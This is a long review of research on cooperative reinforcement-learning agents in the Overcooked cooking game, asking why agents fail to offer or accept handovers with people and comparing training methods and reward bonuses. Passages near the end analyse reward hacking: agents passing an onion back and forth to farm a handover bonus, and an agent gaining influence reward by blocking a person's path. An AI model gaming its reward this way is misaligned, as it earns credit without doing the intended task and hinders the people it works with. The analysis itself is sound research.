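Most Overcooked agents don't use Q-learning. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and learns from games played with the current policy. Fulda and Ventura expect such on-policy learning to prevent some shadowing, because both players drift towards whatever is going well, but not where failed coordination is penalized. Giving the learning algorithm more information may not help either. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two kinds of critic, the part of an agent that estimates how good an action is. One kind receives only one player's actions, and the other, a centralized critic, receives both players' actions. Over 50 runs per method in the climbing game, agents with either kind got stuck. The centralized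 critic had the information about the best joint action, but the players' separate policies couldn't use it.

### How often learners settle for the safe option

The nearest well-studied game is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that standard policy-gradient learning has a low probability of reaching the stag when the penalty for hunting it alone is large enough. For example, suppose each hunter gets 4 points if both hunt the stag and 1 point if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter loses 10 points and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag then earns more on average than hunting hares only if the partner hunts the stag more than about 92% of the time.

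Those hunters have separate rewards. If each instead received the sum of both, the threshold would fall to 37.5%, because a player who went after a hare would also bear the partner's loss. So sharing the reward makes cooperation easier to learn in this game. It can't do so in the kitchen example, where the reward is already shared and working alone earns 3 whatever the partner does. The shared reward discourages offers there only because an offer that the partner ignores earns nothing.

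The trap also appears in games that last many steps. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) reports it in a version of the stag hunt where two agents can chase a monster together or eat apples separately. Agents trained with ordinary policy-gradient learning learned only to eat apples, even with repeated restarts. Two methods meant to widen the search had the same result.

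But learners don't always choose the safe option. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms learned to hunt the stag in all 30 runs of a stag hunt game, while the others did so inconsistently. Two players who both hunted the stag got 5 each, and two who both hunted hares got 2 each. If only one hunted the stag, that player got 0 and the other got 3. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the partner hunts it more than half the time. With a partner who chooses at random, the two options have equal expected payoffs, so small differences between algorithms could determine which one they learn.

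Safe play has an advantage with unreliable partners. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varies how strongly learners avoid risk in a dynamic stag hunt. Cautious learners earned team returns of about 20 and bold ones about 60, but the cautious learners kept more of their return when the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour.

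This suggests that Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) may discourage cooperation, because it deliberately includes untrained and half-trained partners in training. If finished partners accepted 80% of offers, half-trained ones 40% and untrained ones 5%, the average would be about 42%, and an agent that treated all partners alike would learn to work alone. Weak partners raised FCP's scores with the human proxy, but they may also have taught the agent not to rely on anyone. The low number of handovers between FCP agents fits this guess, but their high trigger share with the simulated partner doesn't, unless many of those triggers were filled pots or onions that the agent put down for its own convenience.

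Changing how the agent learns from failure would directly test the shadowed-equilibrium explanation. Matignon and colleagues describe "hysteretic" learners, which raise an estimate quickly after a good result and lower it slowly after a bad one. If the learning rate is ten times higher for raising than for lowering, a learner whose partner accepts 10% of offers would value an offer at about 3.1 points in the kitchen example, instead of the true 1.4. It would keep offering, giving its partner time to learn to accept. If agents trained this way passed far more onions in Counter Circuit, with nothing else changed, that explanation would be much more convincing. But such learners also overrate actions whose good results were luck.

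### Why an agent would ignore an offer

All of this concerns making offers, but the strongest evidence is that agents ignore the offers people make. Caution doesn't explain that, because the agent runs no risk once the person has done their part. In the example, using an onion that a person has put on the counter earns 5 points, while ignoring it earns 1. Even if the agent could still earn the full 3 points for working alone, it would do better to use the onion.

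A likelier cause is that the agent seldom met such situations in training. A neural network produces an action for every state of the game, but training corrects those actions only in states that occur. If onions rarely appear on the middle counter during training, the agent's response to one there is largely a by-product of what it learned in other states.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees only the bulb and has to name the animal. The players don't need a convention, because whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button Alice presses. The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Each Bob did well with his own Alice but failed with others because they preferred buttons whose bulbs he had never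 seen lit, so the failures looked like a clash of conventions. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of these Alices.

Gessler and colleagues noticed something similar when they played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they still had everything they needed to make soup. Training from more varied starting states also recovered more than half of the points that self-play agents lost with unfamiliar partners in Counter Circuit, though those partners were other agents, not people.

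Unfamiliar states may also be the reason why FCP and HSP agents made no soup with the scripted partner that only passed onions.

The two accounts can both be true. If self-play partners stop making offers because nobody accepts them, the final agent will rarely see an onion on the counter. Shadowing would then make that state unfamiliar, and the agent would ignore a person's onion because of that unfamiliarity.

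COLE agents are hard to reconcile with this combined explanation. They passed many onions to their own copies, so they were used to seeing onions on the counter, yet they left 70% of people's offers unused. They may have been unfamiliar with where and when people put the onions down. A copy puts onions on particular squares at particular moments, and a person who uses another square, or arrives while the agent is fetching a dish, creates a state that the agent has hardly seen. Gessler and colleagues likewise attribute many failures between self-play agents to small differences in movement and timing.

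Short tests with one clearly correct action could separate the explanations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) introduced such tests for Overcooked, some with unusual states and others with unusual partners. None of the agents it examined scored above 65%. For onion passing, three experiments would be informative:

| Experiment | Prediction if unanswered offers are the cause | Prediction if unfamiliar states are the cause |
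|---|---|---|
| Put an onion on the counter before the game and have the partner stand still | The agent uses the onion | The agent ignores it or behaves erratically |
| Train the agent with partners that take every onion it offers | The agent makes more offers | The agent still ignores its partner's onions |
| Start training games with onions already on the counter | The agent makes no more offers than before | The agent accepts more offers |

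Researchers could run the motionless-partner experiment on existing agents in an afternoon. They would also need to run it without the onion, since a motionless partner may itself be unfamiliar to the agents.

### Partners that never change

An agent may also fail to lead because leading made no lasting difference to its training partners. FCP and similar methods freeze the partners before the final agent trains. A frozen partner can still react to an onion within reach, but it won't learn to react differently, however often this happens.

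A person might learn to accept the agent's offers. Suppose someone accepts the first offer with a probability of 20%, the second with 40%, the third with 60%, and every later one with 80%. With the payoffs above, the agent is on average 1.6 points behind after two offers, breaks even after four, and gains 1.2 points with each offer after that. With a frozen partner stuck at 20%, it would lose an average of 1.2 points on every offer. Training with frozen partners therefore teaches the agent to give up in a situation where persisting would work with a person who learns this way.

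An agent can still have a reason to find out what kind of frozen partner it has. If a quarter of the partners accept every offer and the rest accept none, an offer earns 2 points on average, 1 less than working alone. But the first offer reveals which kind of partner the agent has, and each later offer to a willing partner earns 2 points more than working alone. Testing the partner therefore raises the agent's expected total if more than two opportunities follow the first offer. To benefit, the agent must remember the game so far, and training must produce this strategy.

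In *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues argue that training an agent with varied partners doesn't guarantee that it will learn to adapt to them. The agent may learn a compromise that works reasonably well with all of them, or it may ignore its partner altogether. Biswas and colleagues instead train their agent with adaptive partners.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) examined when agents learn about their partners without being specifically trained to. Their agents had a memory and played Overcooked with partners who varied in how fast they filled pots and served soup. The researchers also added an action, absent from the ordinary game, that let the agent choose which of these jobs its partner worked on. After training, the researchers tested whether a linear model could predict the partner's speed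 at each job from the agent's memory.

The predictions improved as each game went on, and they were best for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. Agents that trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs retained much less information about their partners, even less than agents trained with only one partner. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent reassigned the work, and the rate of soup production recovered.

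All these partners were frozen, so freezing a partner doesn't by itself stop an agent from learning about it. Learning depended on whether the agent could use the knowledge. The experiment made that unusually easy because the partner always switched jobs when told to, whereas an agent that puts an onion on the counter is only making a suggestion. If the training partners ignore suggestions, the agent can't influence them and has little reason to keep track of what they are like.

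In a further experiment, however, agents that couldn't see their partners trained with partners of varying competence that did only the ingredient work. These agents averaged 9.4 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner. Agents can evidently learn to cope with different partners even when there are no jobs to assign, though coping with a clumsy partner is a lesser skill than leading one.

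### Whether the kitchen is at fault

A critic could say that the agents' behavior is not a flaw. If two players can score well by working separately, a reward for soup does not encourage them to pass onions, and a researcher who wants to see passing should use a different kitchen.

The self-play results give this objection some support. COLE and HSP pairs both earned 120 points in Counter Circuit, although the COLE pair had more than five times as many constructive interdependencies. Biswas and colleagues are also inconsistent about the benefits of passing. In the February version, they call the coordinated strategy more efficient but say it can fail if the partner doesn't cooperate. In the AAAI version, they say that solo and joint strategies can earn similar rewards. Similar rewards would undermine their explanation, because a shadowed equilibrium has to be better than the one the learners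 settle for. If a completed pass earns no more than working alone, agents that work alone have found the best way to play.

It is unclear how much better passing could be. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 163 points in their implementation of Counter Circuit, so 120 is probably not the limit. However, they don't report how many onions those agents passed. A planner could answer the question by finding the best joint score with and without use of the middle counter. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that finds near-optimal joint play, but it was computationally feasible in only two of their five kitchens.

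Gessler and colleagues object more broadly that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. They attribute most coordination failures between separately trained agents to states the agents had not seen in training. Each player can see the whole kitchen, most layouts have few good strategies, and neither player has information that the other needs. Gessler and colleagues' replacement, OvercookedV2, includes kitchens where only one player can see which recipe to cook and has to convey it to the other.

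These objections excuse an agent for not offering onions, but they are less convincing when the agent ignores onions a person has offered. The person has already spent time bringing them, and the agent wastes that time by taking the long walk to the dispenser instead. It also makes little difference to that person whether the agent lacks a cooperative strategy or merely fails to recognise an onion in an unusual place. The problem would not show up in kitchens that require cooperation, because an agent with no other source of onions has to take the ones its partner provides.

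## Whether more varied partners and kitchens solve the problem

If agents ignore onions on the counter because they rarely saw any there in training, more varied training games should help. Whether such training would also teach them to offer onions is less clear. A varied set of partners will probably include some that leave onions on the counter, so the agent can practice using them. But the set may not include any that reliably take the agent's onions, and without such partners, offering them isn't worthwhile.

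### Partners with hidden preferences

The clearest case of too little variety comes from Yu and colleagues (2023), who tested agents in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing. FCP's training partners had all made onion soup, so the final agent added onions to a person's tomatoes.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) fills this gap with partners that have random private rewards. In Counter Circuit, for example, a partner may get −10, 0 or 10 points for taking an onion from the dispenser, and separately −10, 0 or 10 for putting one in a pot. Yu and colleagues trained 36 of these partners, kept 18 that behaved very differently from one another, and mixed them with 18 partners from MEP.

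Some combinations of weights should lead a partner to put onions on counters, even though no weight applies to that action directly. A partner that gains 10 for taking an onion from the dispenser and loses 10 for putting it in a pot does best to leave its onions on counters and go back for more. A partner with the opposite weights gains most from onions that somebody else has fetched, so it should readily take what the agent puts down. Each combination should come up about once in nine draws. HSP could therefore give an agent practice in both accepting and offering onions, if the partners did learn these strategies.

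Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward would make a partner play that way. The proof covers only partners that don't adapt, so it doesn't apply to a person who accepts more onions as the game goes on.

With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, HSP teams averaged 278 points, while teams using the other methods averaged 16 to 23. Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, HSP agents made an average of 1.41 correct additions of a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes, while the other agents made none. HSP agents still put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

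In these games the person starts a tomato soup and the agent follows. The training discouraged the agent from starting one itself. To guide learning in this kitchen, Yu and colleagues gave the final agent 10 extra points for a useful tomato pickup but took away 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The same adjustments seem to have applied to every method, so they don't explain HSP's advantage.

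The results in Counter Circuit are closer to evidence of initiative. Yu and colleagues report, based on the volunteers' feedback, that only the HSP agent could play either half of the onion-passing strategy, so it could make offers as well as accept them. It also passed onions with people more often than the other agents did. HSP teams scored about 155 points, roughly 20 more than the next best teams.

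This seems to conflict with the games that Biswas and colleagues recorded, in which HSP agents left 81% of people's offers unused. Practice may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues' volunteers could explore each agent's behaviour without a time limit before they played 24 scored games, so they could learn when and where an agent takes onions. Yu and colleagues also slowed the agents to roughly human speed. They note that people who are told to score highly may adapt to the agent. Because they count only successful passes, an agent could do well on their measure while ignoring many offers or starting few of the passes itself.

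Yu and colleagues also tested a scripted partner that keeps putting onions on the counters of Counter Circuit. HSP teams averaged 108 points with it and FCP teams 64, whereas both types of agent scored nothing with the similar partner that Biswas and colleagues wrote. Counters full of onions therefore don't by themselves stop such agents from cooking. Yu and colleagues' partner walks to a random free square when it can't put anything down, so it is less likely to block the agent for long. It is therefore more plausible that the zero scores came from Biswas and colleagues' partner blocking the corridor.

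### Kitchens the agent has never seen

Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2025, varies the kitchen instead of the partner. A program generates layouts by moving the onions, pots and serving area and by turning the room, and a single agent learns by self-play across all of them. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ S(π, π; m) ],

where S is the team's expected score, m is a randomly generated kitchen, and π appears twice because the agent plays with its own copy. A routine that relies on one particular counter is of little use in thousands of different kitchens, so the agent has to learn habits that work more widely. Jha and colleagues found that this improved play with people, even though the agent had trained only with itself.

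The benefit varies by kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compares methods by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. CEC averaged 175 points to FCP's 166 in Coordination Ring, but 52 to FCP's 107 in Counter Circuit.

Varied surroundings also don't prevent self-play agents from forming conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* shows this in a game with two goals, where two players score only if they stand on the same goal. FCP agents failed when the goals moved. CEC agents handled the new positions but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, CEC scored about half as much as its successor, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which the paper introduces.

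CECP combines the two kinds of variety, which Jha and colleagues had tried without much success. It follows FCP's two stages, but trains both the partners and the final agent across generated kitchens. The partner population comes from six self-play agents, and the final agent's objective becomes

J(π) = E[ S(π, p; m) ],

where p is a random partner from the population. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so good predictions require some knowledge of the partner. Cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed this task.

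In the November 2026 study with 73 people, participants scored significantly higher with CECP than with any of the other five methods, which included FCP, MEP and CEC. They also said it adapted to them better, frustrated them less and got in their way less. CECP and CEC had never trained in the two test kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, whereas the other four methods had each trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

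The generated kitchens and the prediction task are more likely than partner variety to be the main reasons for CECP's success. The researchers measured how much the partners in each population differ in what they do in the same state, with higher numbers meaning more variety. Over the five original kitchens, CECP's population averaged 0.30, FCP's 0.31 and MEP's 0.34. CoMeDi, another of the six methods, had the most varied population, at 0.43.

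*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) gives a reason why varied partners may not be enough. An agent learning a set of reusable skills can make them look different through small variations in its own behaviour, without responding to its partner. The paper's method therefore adds a bonus for skills that stay recognisable across similar partners and differ across dissimilar ones. It outperformed several population methods, though only with simulated partners and human proxies.

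CECP agents do respond to their partners. In one test, an agent in Coordination Ring held an onion while the upper pot contained two onions and the right-hand pot one. With a well-trained partner, it tended to use the right-hand pot, which was nearer, leaving both pots one onion short and relying on the partner to bring more. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. An agent needs to judge whether a partner will do their share to decide when an offer is worthwhile.

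Predicting a partner mainly helps an agent follow. The prediction task rewards an agent for knowing where its partner will go next, whether or not the agent influenced that move. The study with people did not count passes or record who started them, and a purely responsive agent could earn the same ratings.

### Partners that avoid certain situations

State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), from May 2026, creates variety without changing the kitchen or training a separate population. During training, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* picks one or more states of the game and penalises a set of partners for entering them. The partners' reward is

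R − α if the new state is blocked, and R otherwise,

where α sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty also grows as the game gets closer to a blocked state. A partner that has to avoid the usual route past a pot, for example, must find another way to make soup. The final agent trains half the time with such partners and half with its own copies, and receives the ordinary reward throughout. Blocking an essential state, such as the one in which a player picks up a plate, would leave the partner nearly useless, so the method gradually selects such states less often.

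In Counter Circuit, SBC averaged 168 points in cross-play. Without the blocked partners, the average fell to 38, so variety clearly mattered here. SBC agents also averaged 246 points when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 158 for plain self-play. Plain self-play had evidently settled on a much poorer way of playing, as we would expect from the trap described in the previous section. The researchers don't report whether the better teams passed more onions.

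Forty people then each played 35 60-second games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five original kitchens. SBC had the highest score in all five. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest average rating for the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team".

Each of these results could come from an agent that never leads. Suppose a person puts ten onions on the counter, and a new training method gets the agent to take six of them instead of two. Handovers triple, the score probably rises, and the person thinks better of the agent, but the person still made every offer. An agent that always steps aside will also collide less. And because the collision measure divides by deliveries, a team that delivers more soup looks smoother even if its members bump into each other just as often.

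The study does include something close to a record of who offers and who accepts. The researchers counted several actions in the games with people and averaged them over the five kitchens:

| Method | Passes per game | Receipts per game | Deliveries per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| FCP | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| E3T | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
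| SBC | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

E3T trains an agent with partners that sometimes act at random, and GAMMA generates partners from a learned model of how partners behave. The researchers don't specify whose actions the table covers, but the figures most likely count the agent's own. They are unlikely to be team totals, because the MEP and SBC rows show more objects received than passed, which is impossible for a team as a whole.

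On that reading, SBC agents received more than any others but passed no more than FCP or GAMMA agents, so their improvement over FCP is entirely in receiving. The researchers describe both passing and receiving as substantially higher with SBC, but for passing this is true only in comparison with some of the methods. FCP agents passed nearly twice as often as they received, which fits the earlier sign that they started most of their handovers with people.

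The averages may also tell us little about kitchens where cooperation is optional. An average of 1.4 passes means seven passes over five games, one in each kitchen, and all seven could come from the game of Forced Coordination. There is no count of the objects that people put down, so we don't know what share of offers each agent accepted. A separate table for Counter Circuit, with both players' passes and receipts, would answer much of the question.

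### Programs written by language models

The best recent results with unfamiliar partners come from agents that did not train with varied partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave large language models the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The models could test their programs only in self-play, but were told to maximise the score with partners written independently by others and to avoid private conventions.

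Across the six kitchens of OvercookedV2, the best of these programs averaged 137 to 218 points when paired with programs from other runs of the same model, compared with 7 to 112 for the best earlier methods. The programs also set new records in Yokai, a cooperative game about hidden coloured cards. In one version, a model's programs averaged 6.9 points with each other, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people.

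In both games, the programs played with other generated programs, not with people. The human pairs in Yokai played only with each other. Chirra and colleagues also used a third game, Hanabi, in which the partners were bots trained on records of human play or written to follow human conventions. They warn against treating any of the results as evidence of effective coordination with people in real settings.

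The results still weaken the idea that an agent must meet many kinds of partner before it can cope with unfamiliar ones. Chirra and colleagues also asked models to maximise only their self-play score, and the most capable models then wrote programs with a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, so the stated goal made a difference. Language models also have a great deal of knowledge from earlier training, possibly including descriptions of these kitchens. One of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, could not name any of the six kitchens, but the Claude models named them all.

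Some of the programs contain explicit first moves. In one kitchen, only one player can see which soup the customer wants, and the other has to cook and deliver it. If the cook has food ready but has received no usable signal, a program written by Claude Fable 5.1 can put an empty plate on a shared counter, which is a trigger in the strict sense. The partner can fill the plate with the right soup and pass it back. The cook offers another plate if the exchange works, and eventually retrieves the first one if nobody takes it.

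Chirra and colleagues chose this example to illustrate what the programs can do, and don't report how often the cook offered a plate or how often a partner filled it. The kitchen also hides information the team needs, which gives the cook a stronger reason to initiate cooperation than an agent has in Counter Circuit. But a researcher can read the code to see when such a program will make an offer, which is much harder with a neural network. Running these programs with people in Counter Circuit, and logging every object that either player puts down, would show whether the programs initiate cooperation when they don't have to.

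## Rewarding agents for acts that help a partner

Training with more varied partners has made agents better at accepting what people offer, but there is little sign that the agents offer more themselves. A more direct remedy is to reward agents for cooperating as well as for delivering soup.

### A bonus for completed handovers

In the AAAI version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues turn their measure of cooperation into a training reward,

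r = r_task + α · r_teaming,

where r_teaming measures constructive interdependence (handovers that contribute to a delivered soup) and α is 0.3. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million time steps with this reward and, for comparison, with the task reward alone. Constructive interdependence hardly changed under the task reward alone. With the bonus it rose for all three methods, while the task reward stayed about the same.

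Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the evidence consists of training curves. They report no games between people and agents trained with the bonus. *NestRL*, a later study by Biswas and colleagues, had 25 human participants but tested a different training method.

The task reward stayed steady, which fits poorly with Biswas and colleagues' view that the agents were stuck in a shadowed equilibrium. If they had been, learning to pass objects should have raised the score. Either passing is worth no more than working alone in this kitchen, or the agents often passed objects when it saved no time. Biswas and colleagues don't name the kitchen when they describe the experiment, but it was presumably Counter Circuit, because in Forced Coordination the number of useful handovers can hardly rise unless the score does too.

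The curves also don't show who started the additional handovers. Each handover needs a giver and a receiver, and the team earns the bonus whichever role the agent plays. An agent that learned only to collect its partner's onions could produce the same curve as one that learned to put onions down. Separate curves for the agent's giving and receiving would show which it learned.

A bonus can also make an agent less compatible with partners who trained without it. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, study agents that have the same final goal but different shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate steps. With such partners in Overcooked, their method earned 62% to 119% more task reward than standard zero-shot methods. An agent that learned among partners with a handover bonus might rely on more handovers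 than a person wants to make.

### Passing an onion back and forth

The simplest bonus rewards every handover. Sheng and Paleja tried this in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, published in May 2026. They trained teams of three agents in Overcooked, giving them a bonus whenever one agent put an object down and another picked it up shortly afterwards. In a kitchen called Pipeline, where onions have to pass along a chain of players to reach a pot, teams averaged 48 points with the bonus and 105 without it. In Asymmetric Advantages, where some players are closer to the ingredients or pots than others, they averaged 108 points with the bonus and 177 without it.

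Results varied widely across the 12 training runs. Sheng and Paleja suggest that some teams got stuck exchanging items without making progress, while others largely ignored the bonus. Getting stuck in these exchanges is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Two players at a counter can complete a handover every two time steps, one putting the onion down and the other picking it up. In a 400-step game they could make about 200 handovers, which at 1 point each would earn as much as ten soups at the usual 20 points.

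Biswas and colleagues' bonus rules out this trick by giving nothing for looping exchanges. One soup involves three onions, an empty dish and a filled dish, so at most five handovers across a counter can earn the bonus. If each adds 0.3 points, a team can gain at most 1.5 points per soup. Passing everything would then increase the team's total reward only if it slowed the team down by less than about 7%.

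An agent could still act wastefully within that limit. For example, an agent standing at a pot could put its onion on the counter and leave its partner to cook it. This would count as constructive although it helps nobody.

A more serious weakness is that the bonus arrives late. Nobody can tell whether a handover was constructive until the soup is delivered, so the bonus depends on the same long chain of correct moves as the task reward. It makes a successful handover more valuable, but it doesn't help agents much in discovering one early in training.

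### Rewarding an action for what a teammate does next

Sheng and Paleja's own method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), provides feedback within a few time steps. At each step, it identifies the action expected to change the kitchen most, judging by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. Two learned predictors then estimate the probability that a teammate will take this action within the next K steps. One predictor, ω, uses only what the players currently observe. The other, q, also uses the action that the agent has just taken. Agent i's influence reward is

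rᵢ = 1/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max( q(yⱼ = 1 | o, aᵢ) − ω(yⱼ = 1 | o), 0 ),

where n is the number of players, o is what they all observe, aᵢ is agent i's action, and yⱼ = 1 means that teammate j follows up in time. The sum covers all of agent i's teammates.

Suppose an agent is holding an onion beside a shared counter. A teammate follows up 80% of the time if the agent puts the onion down and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the agent puts the onion down half the time in this situation, ω predicts a 50% chance of a follow-up. Putting the onion down raises this to 80%, a gain of 0.3. If the same action lowers a second teammate's chance of following up from 40% to 35%, the loss counts as 0, so the agent's reward is the average of 0.3 and 0, or 0.15. Sheng and Paleja multiply the reward by 5, giving 0.75. In their experiments, the typical reward before multiplication was only about 0.001.

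They set the window, K, to 4. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, average returns were 32% higher with K = 4 than with K = 1. A window of 1 often leaves a teammate no time to walk to the counter. Extending the window to K = 7 lowered returns by 32%, probably because teammates then often took the action for unrelated reasons.

Subtracting ω gives some protection against passing an onion back and forth. If the agent in the example put the onion down 95% of the time, the follow-up probability predicted by ω would be 77%, and the gain from that teammate would shrink to 0.03. A completely predictable exchange would earn nothing, even if it were a useful handover, so this reward is better suited to starting cooperation than to maintaining it.

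The protection is incomplete, however, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the onion reaches a soup. The teammate may not have to touch the onion, since picking up an onion, filling a pot and delivering a soup are all the same action, "interact". When "interact" is the action expected to change the kitchen most, any use of it within four steps counts as a follow-up.

Sheng and Paleja also tested the influence reward without the rest of their method. They used MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and averaged the scores over 12 training runs:

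| Kitchen | Players | Without influence reward | With influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 3 | 105.1 | 155.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 176.7 | 195.6 |
| Pipeline | 2 | 191.2 | 222.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 280.8 | 304.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 2 | 265.0 | 266.8 |
| Cramped Room | 2 | 306.5 | 310.1 |

The influence reward raised the score by 48% in three-player Pipeline, where the simple handoff bonus had more than halved it. This is good evidence that agents learn different behaviour from the two rewards. The agents were still far from playing well. Sheng and Paleja state that ordinary MAPPO agents scored 68% less than a hand-written passing routine in that kitchen, which implies that the routine earned roughly 330 points.

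In Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, where one player can make soup alone, the influence reward barely changed the score. The agents may have passed more objects without scoring higher, or played much as before. Counter Circuit was not tested, so it is unknown whether this reward would lead agents to offer onions there.

### Steering towards a better style of play

The influence reward is only the first part of IBTS. The full method works as follows:

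1. Five teams learn by self-play. They earn the task reward, the influence reward and a small diversity bonus like MEP's.
2. A classifier learns to recognise these teams from 20 steps of play, using the players' positions, the directions they face, the objects they hold and their actions. Given a new game, it estimates how closely the recent play resembles each team.
3. New agents train with members of these teams, which no longer learn. They earn the task reward and a steering reward for moving the game towards the style of a higher-scoring team.
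4. A single final agent learns to imitate the agents from the third step, so that it can play in any position.

For the steering reward, each team m has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it plays. If p(m) is the classifier's estimate that recent play resembles team m, the quality of the current style is

Q = Σ p(m) S(m).

The agent earns half of any increase in Q over the next ten steps. Suppose there are two teams, with quality scores of 1 and 0.4. If there is a 30% probability that play resembles the better team's, Q is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If that probability is 60% ten steps later, Q is 0.76, and the agent earns half of the 0.18 increase, or 0.09.

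Sheng and Paleja do not penalize the agent when Q falls, in order to keep training stable. In principle, an agent could therefore earn the reward repeatedly by letting the style get worse and then improving it again, but the reward is too small to make this a good substitute for delivering soup.

In the third step, the agent gets no direct reward for making an offer. It learns to steer the person towards whichever style scored best. If the partner starts every handover in that style, steering well would mean getting the person to start every handover too.

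In simulation, the complete method did best in layouts where the team needs a long chain of handovers. In Pipeline, IBTS averaged 231.7 points with two players and 148.3 with three, compared with 198.8 and 126.6 for MEP. In two-player Asymmetric Advantages, where an onion source is close to the pot, plain self-play scored slightly higher than IBTS (800.9 to 775.7). These scores can't be compared with those from most other studies, because a soup seems to be worth 34 points here, including rewards for filling the pot and collecting the soup.

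Sheng and Paleja also paired the agents with GPT-5-mini, a small and now old language model, which they instructed to act agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The extraverted partner was supposed to take the lead, and the neurotic one to avoid uncertain handoffs. IBTS averaged 186.9 points across the three personalities, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, 133.7 for MEP and 110.6 for FCP. They report only scores, so we can't tell how often the agent made the first move with each personality.

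### Games with one or two people

Thirty people aged 20 to 35 took part in the study of IBTS with human players. Ten played one-on-one with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with a single agent. Each person played nine games, one with each agent (IBTS, MEP and GAMMA) in each of Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages. Participants were not allowed to talk, and the game advanced only when every player had chosen an action, so the agents could not outpace them.

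*Beyond Partner Diversity* reports significant differences in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| Kitchen | People on the team | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1 | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In Pipeline, the p-values were 0.039 against MEP and 0.0039 against GAMMA. The second is the lowest possible value for this test with ten people after Sheng and Paleja's correction, so apparently all ten scored higher with IBTS than with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, both p-values were 0.035. Sheng and Paleja corrected only for the two comparisons within each kitchen. If they had corrected for all 12 comparisons in the study, only the difference from GAMMA in Pipeline would remain significant.

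After playing all three kitchens with an agent, participants rated it from 1 to 5 on questions about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. Sheng and Paleja describe IBTS's ratings as generally favourable compared with those of the other agents, but present the ratings only in a chart, without significance tests. In the teams with two people, participants trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

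One statement, "I had to carry the weight to make the team better", comes close to measuring the burden on the person, but Sheng and Paleja combine the responses to it with the other answers in their published ratings. Participants also completed a workload questionnaire, but the paper doesn't report the results.

Sheng and Paleja didn't compare IBTS with TALENTS, the method introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), although they acknowledge that TALENTS outperforms MEP and GAMMA. They left it out because it relies on hand-designed high-level actions, which would give it extra knowledge of the task. Excluding it makes the comparison of training methods fairer, but leaves open whether IBTS is the best available partner for people. They also didn't have people play with a version of IBTS trained without the influence reward, so the gains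 could have come from the steering.

Both significant results come from kitchens where the team can't make soup without handovers. The study didn't count who started those handovers, and none of its kitchens is quite like Counter Circuit, where the agent could ignore people's onions and still do well.

### Influence and help

An agent can influence someone without helping them. Suppose an agent blocks a corridor, and the person puts down their onion because they can't get past. The agent has made the "interact" action more likely, so it could earn an influence reward even though it only got in the way.

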